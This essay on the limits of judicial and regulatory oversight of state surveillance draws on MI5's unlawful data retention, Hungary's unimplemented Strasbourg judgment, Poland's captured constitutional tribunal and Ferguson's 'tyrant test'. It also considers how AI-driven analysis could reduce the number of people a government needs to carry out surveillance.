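| January 2019 | A board committee decides to inform the commissioner | A week later, MI5 writes to the commissioner that the new surveillance law has strengthened its "culture of legal compliance" |

MI5 finally briefed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge in charge of oversight, about the problem on 27 February 2019. No inspector had found it. About two months earlier, an internal MI5 paper had warned that if the commissioner or the tribunal discovered the problem first, the agency could expect public censure and calls to curb its powers.

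The Home Office had missed the warnings partly because of how MI5 presented them. They appeared in a risk register, and the official responsible for overseeing MI5 took them to mean that the agency might break the law one day, when it was already doing so. The tribunal found no evidence that MI5 officers had tried to hide anything, but it called the board's silence a serious misjudgement.

The commissioner, Adrian Fulford, acted quickly once he knew of the breaches, which had lasted more than four years. He sent inspectors in March, and on 5 April he ruled that MI5 had undoubtedly held data unlawfully. He warned that judges would probably refuse future warrants unless MI5 could show that it would handle new material properly. By October, after about eight months of repairs, his inspectors considered the new arrangements adequate, although MI5 had only begun to delete the old data.

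The tribunal's own ruling came in January 2023 and changed much less. Liberty and Privacy International wanted it to cancel the unlawful warrants and have the data destroyed. It refused because MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material too long, because nobody could reliably work out which warrants were unlawful, and because destroying the data would be very damaging to national security. It also dismissed the groups' wider challenge to the safeguards in the surveillance laws, Euronews (2023) reported. Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers' Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023) reports another finding, that MI5 had breached its duty of candour to the tribunal in an earlier case. The judges in that case had therefore assessed MI5's safeguards without knowing the agency was breaking them.

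The tribunal took the events of 2019 as proof that oversight works. That is a fair reading of the months after MI5 admitted the problem, but earlier inspections had not uncovered its full extent. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights judged Britain's rules on storing and deleting intercepted material adequate, but a court cannot tell from the rules alone whether anyone follows them.

Fulford had more influence than the tribunal because MI5 needed his office to approve its next warrants. A data protection authority that inspects police analysis software after the fact has no such leverage. Legislators could create such leverage by making permission to run such software expire each year unless an independent body renews it.

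### Audits elsewhere

After the Snowden disclosures, Germany's federal data protection commissioner inspected the listening station that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, ran at Bad Aibling in Bavaria. In her report, she listed 18 serious legal violations, including seven databases that the BND ran without the formal orders required by law, and complained that the service had obstructed the inspection. The public learned of this only because the news site netzpolitik.org published the secret report in September 2016. The next month, the Bundestag gave much of the BND's foreign surveillance an explicit legal basis by passing the law that the constitutional court rejected in 2020.

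The EU also changed the law after a regulator ordered its police agency, Europol, to delete data. In 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU bodies, opened an inquiry into large datasets that national police forces had sent to Europol for analysis. The datasets included data about people with no known link to crime. In January 2022 the supervisor ordered Europol to delete such data once it was more than six months old. By the end of June, the EU legislature had changed Europol's rules so that the agency could keep much of it. The supervisor sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed the case as inadmissible.

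Allegations can also turn out to be weak. In 2020 Denmark's intelligence oversight board, using material from a whistleblower, accused the military intelligence service of withholding information from it. A commission of judges cleared the service in December 2021.

Insiders helped expose most of these cases. MI5 reported itself, a leak made the German audit public, and a whistleblower started the Danish inquiry. In Hesse, a lawsuit revealed that the police were not labelling their data. Some breaches presumably never come to light, so the known cases can't show how common breaches are.

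### Judgments that governments leave unimplemented

An agency that breaks a rule quietly at least has to worry about discovery. Hungary's government openly left a judgment unimplemented for ten years.

Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, who worked for a group that monitored the government, challenged the powers of Hungary's anti-terrorism police. With the justice minister's permission, the police could secretly search homes, open letters and intercept communications. The law quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* gave the minister 72 hours to decide, and let a request identify its targets by name or simply "as a range of persons". On 12 January 2016 the court unanimously found a violation of Article 8, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022). The judges objected that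 the law could reach almost anyone and that the executive alone made the decision.

Seven years later, the governments that supervise compliance were still asking Hungary to change the law "without further delay", according to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance* (2023). In July, Hüttl (2026) wrote in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik* that the justice minister still decides on most of the gravest national security surveillance. By then Viktor Orbán had lost power and a new government had promised to restore the rule of law.

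Under Orbán, justice ministers granted 18,906 surveillance permits, according to figures released this summer and reported in Népszava's *Az Orbán-kormány idején 56 százalékkal több titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek* (2026). The counts for each service in *Orbánék még a szocialistáknál is paranoiásabbak voltak* (Német, 2026) add up to 46 refusals in almost 19,000 requests, or about one in 400. The military intelligence service made 1,370 requests and was never refused. Requests peaked in 2021, five years after the Strasbourg judgment.

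Services may drop weak requests before submitting them, so a low refusal rate does not prove that nobody read the requests. A judge would not necessarily refuse many more. In the same letter of January 2019, MI5 told its commissioner that it still got the vast majority of its warrants once judges as well as ministers had to approve them. The argument for using judges is that they don't answer to the government, whose critics may be named in the requests. This was a practical concern in Hungary, because experts had found traces of Pegasus, spyware that takes over a phone, on devices belonging to journalists, activists and a lawyer.

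Poland replaced its surveillance law after a court ruling but kept the main fault. In July 2014 its Constitutional Tribunal ruled that police and intelligence services needed independent control over their access to phone records, and gave parliament 18 months to provide it. Early in 2016 a new government led by the Law and Justice party passed an act that gives courts reports on this access every six months. The courts see these reports only after the services have used the data. In May 2024 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland's rules on covert surveillance, data retention and counter-terrorism all violated Article 8. Less than two months later, under another government, parliament passed a new electronic communications law that again made companies store everyone's traffic and location data for 12 months. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group whose staff were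 among the applicants in the Strasbourg case, has since backed activists who are asking the four largest phone companies to delete their records.

Poland is not unusual in this. In its *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*, EDRi accuses the vast majority of EU states of ignoring the CJEU since 2014 and keeping illegal retention laws. "Ignoring" is too strong for countries such as Belgium that rewrote their laws in response, but many did very little. In the Czech Republic, the journalist Jan Cibulka needed more than four years to win a Prague court ruling that the blanket collection of his data was illegal, and the ruling did not repeal the law for everyone else.

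The European Commission can take a state that breaches EU law to the CJEU, which can eventually impose fines. The Commission sued Germany for having no data retention law while the Data Retention Directive was in force, but it has not sued states for keeping general data retention after the court rejected it. Member states have therefore faced little risk of enforcement by the Commission, which is now preparing new retention rules.

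### Who controls the constitutional court

Governments can also avoid unfavorable rulings by choosing the judges. After winning a two-thirds majority in 2010, Orbán's Fidesz party changed the rules so that it could nominate constitutional judges without other parties' support, and enlarged the court from 11 to 15 members. From 2012, ordinary citizens could no longer challenge a law, even one on secret surveillance, without showing that it affected them.

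Szabó and Vissy took their case to Hungary's Constitutional Court before going to the European Court of Human Rights. In November 2013 the Constitutional Court accepted that a minister could authorise surveillance and required only that the minister give reasons. Nobody can know whether the court's earlier members would have decided differently, but the judges in Strasbourg unanimously found the system inadequate.

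From late 2015, Poland's Law and Justice majority placed its own judges on the Constitutional Tribunal, including three in seats that the previous parliament had already filled. Adam Bodnar, then the country's human rights commissioner, had asked the tribunal to review the 2016 surveillance act, but he withdrew the case in 2018 because he no longer trusted the panel to decide it lawfully. The best available domestic route to annulling the act was closed, and the European Court of Human Rights took another six years to rule.

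Bodnar later became justice minister and reported that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Polish courts had to approve such surveillance, but judges generally did not know how powerful Pegasus was. Parliament set up an inquiry, which continued even after the tribunal declared it unconstitutional in September 2024.

Restoring a court is harder than capturing it. The new Polish government stopped publishing the tribunal's rulings and passed laws to rebuild it, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, sent those laws to the tribunal for review. Ignoring a captured court may be justified, but it gives the next government a precedent for ignoring an independent one.

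The Tisza party of Hungary's new prime minister, Péter Magyar, won enough seats in April 2026 to amend the constitution, according to OSW's *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026). Magyar moved to dismiss the president and Péter Polt, the head of the Constitutional Court. In *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (2026), Jaraczewski considers this perilous but necessary. In July, parliament elected Tisza's candidate to the court in a rushed procedure that critics compared to Orbán's methods, according to HRT's *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda* (2026).

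Hungary's parliament was due to elect five more Constitutional Court judges in mid-September. Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) calculated that even with them, judges without ties to Fidesz would not have a majority. The newspaper had no doubts about the candidates' qualifications, but noted that Tisza was choosing them alone under the rules it had inherited. The court has already declined to stop Tisza once. According to Novinky's *Ústavní soud dal Magyarovi zelenou, když odmítl stížnosti Orbánovy strany* (2026), in August it rejected three Fidesz complaints against a constitutional amendment, saying it had no power to decide them. Fidesz itself had barred the court in 2013 from reviewing the substance of amendments.

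### When governments comply

Political scientists have tried to explain why governments with police and armies obey courts that have neither. Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005) gives two conditions. The public must support the court, and voters must be able to notice when politicians evade its rulings. In simplified form, evading a ruling pays if

B > p × C

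where B is what the government gains by evasion, p is the chance that voters notice and C is the political cost if they do. If exposure would cost ten times as much as evasion gains, evasion pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Vanberg found that Germany's constitutional court was more willing to strike down laws in policy areas that the public could follow easily, which suggests that judges make a similar calculation.

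Secret surveillance has a very low p. MI5's internal paper of December 2018 comes close to applying the formula, since it recommended disclosure partly because discovery would be damaging. Automation may raise B, because a power to search everyone's records is worth more when software can read them. It could lower p, because fewer people know what the system does, or raise it, because a computer can record every query and those records can expose misuse if someone outside the agency can read them.

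In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared constitutions with governments' behaviour around the world. They found that writing down individual rights, such as free speech, made little difference on average. Constitutional protection made more difference for rights that people exercise through organisations, such as the rights to form unions and political parties and to practise a religion. Churches and unions have members, money and a direct interest in defending the rights they depend on. But Chilton and Versteeg think even these rights can slow a determined government but seldom stop it.

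Privacy is mostly an individual right, and people whose phone records the state has searched are not organized the way union members are. GFF and the Ligue des droits humains partly make up for this, but they depend on donations and volunteers. Phone companies fought data retention but have little reason to fight police analysis, so on this theory courts will find it harder to enforce limits on analysis than on storage. The theory is less certain for Germany than for the average country, because the averages include many states whose courts were never independent.

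### Fewer people who can refuse

These conditions matter more if AI also changes who carries out surveillance. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and well over 100,000 informers in a country of some 16 million. People had to open the letters, transcribe the calls and write the reports. Someone doing that work can stall, warn a friend, resign or talk to a journalist. Language models can do much of it instead, so a government needs fewer people to cooperate and can more easily choose them for their loyalty.

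On this argument, courts may be judging the wrong thing when they ask whether a power is proportionate when the present government uses it. A police platform with a lawful purpose, careful users and strict conditions can still give a later government a ready-made way to find its opponents. That government would have to change the rules or the people who apply them, but it would not have to build anything or recruit thousands of officers.

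Part of this has happened in Hungary without AI. Justice ministers already had the power to authorise surveillance before Orbán took office, and granted an average of 755 permits a year between 2002 and 2010. Under Orbán the average was 1,181. As Német points out, the figures don't show who was targeted or how many people were, so the increase alone doesn't prove abuse. But each government inherited the power from the last, and the Tisza government now holds it.

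Sania and colleagues found that AI systems in democracies and autocracies share many of the features that make them useful for repression, including the reuse of administrative records for policing and political punishment. They had expected sharp differences. They also found that splitting a system among several bodies is not a safeguard in itself, because each body can then blame another. They chose their six cases partly because public documents existed, so the study shows that these features can occur in a democracy but not how often they do.

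The Stasi is a weak point in the argument, because it needed a huge staff and most people cooperated. A government that identifies its critics by machine also still needs police to arrest them and courts to convict them, as Hungary found when more than 100,000 people marched at Budapest Pride. Automation reduces the labor of watching people more than the labor of punishing them. But some punishments need few people, such as when an official refuses someone a permit, a public job or a research grant.

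Suppliers also gain power, and Ulrich Kelber, writing for Verfassungsblog, worries most about those outside Europe. He wants clear red lines, and open systems that independent experts can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Such systems would reduce suppliers' power over the police, but they could be just as useful to an authoritarian government in Europe.

Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, adds that ministers have to answer to parliament for what their officials do, and cannot do so if they don't understand the software. MI5's leaders similarly explained their late disclosure by saying they had not sufficiently understood the problems, even though the system was inside their own agency.

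Courts can sometimes deal with a supplier's secrecy. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a disabled woman in West Virginia whose care budget fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a secret algorithm. A federal court found that this violated her right to due process, because nobody could say which factors had produced the figure. But she knew her budget had shrunk, while a person whom an algorithm has marked for closer surveillance usually has no such evidence to show a judge.

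### What delay is worth

Defenders of judicial review can answer that delay, publicity and forced redesign constrain a government even when it never fully complies. Germany has gone more than 16 years without general data retention. A government that must wait five years for a surveillance power may lose an election before getting it. If the government has to narrow the power, its successor also has less to misuse.

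Even lost cases can be useful. Hüttl explains that the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union started about a dozen proceedings over Pegasus, expecting to lose most of them, to obtain information, document violations and preserve the facts for a later inquiry. One lawsuit, which took years, forced the ministry to disclose that the services had made 6,129 new surveillance requests between January 2017 and July 2021. A new government that wants to reform the system can start from this record and from a Strasbourg judgment that lists its faults.

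This reply is convincing where elections still change governments, though a record of abuse helps only if the next government prefers reform to keeping the power for itself. It also works better for data storage than for software already in use, because a court can delay a retention law before companies have stored anything, whereas Hesse's police kept their platform throughout the litigation.

### Rules for a ruler one does not trust

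In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test*, the American law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson (2021) proposes a "tyrant test" for police technology, which starts from the assumption that the government will abuse the power and works backwards to the checks needed to contain it. He finds three common attitudes to the technology inadequate. Some people trust the police to use it well, some see every new tool as a trap and want it banned, and some hope to manage it with audits and technical rules.

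Those checks come from legislatures, courts, local communities and individuals with rights they can enforce. They are meant to overlap, so that if one fails, others remain. Ferguson takes the model from the Fourth Amendment, whose framers feared a powerful central government but still let it carry out searches. His test therefore permits some surveillance technology.

In proportionality review, courts decide whether a law's benefits justify its burdens, and they usually assume that the safeguards in the statute will work. Applying the tyrant test means identifying who could still stop the system if the people in charge wanted to misuse it. Germany's constitutional court partly follows this approach by judging a law by everything it permits, whatever the police currently intend. But the court still assumes that officials will obey the conditions it sets.

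The two tests can produce different results for the same platform. A court might well uphold a statute that lets police link all their databases, but only to prevent killings and only after a senior officer has given written reasons. The statute would fail the tyrant test, because the government appoints the senior officer and controls the logs. To pass, it might have to give an outside body its own copy of the logs, require a judge's approval and keep some databases off the platform.

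Such precautions slow police work, which may harm some victims, and they bring no benefit if a future tyrant never appears. Ferguson's local checks are also better suited to the thousands of separate police forces in the United States than to a national intelligence service. And a party with a two-thirds majority can abolish most domestic checks, as Fidesz showed in Hungary.

A government is most likely to accept such limits when it can imagine losing office. Magyar's Tisza party could transfer the justice minister's power to authorize surveillance to judges while it has the votes. That would finally carry out the 2016 judgment and protect Tisza's own politicians if Fidesz returned to power.
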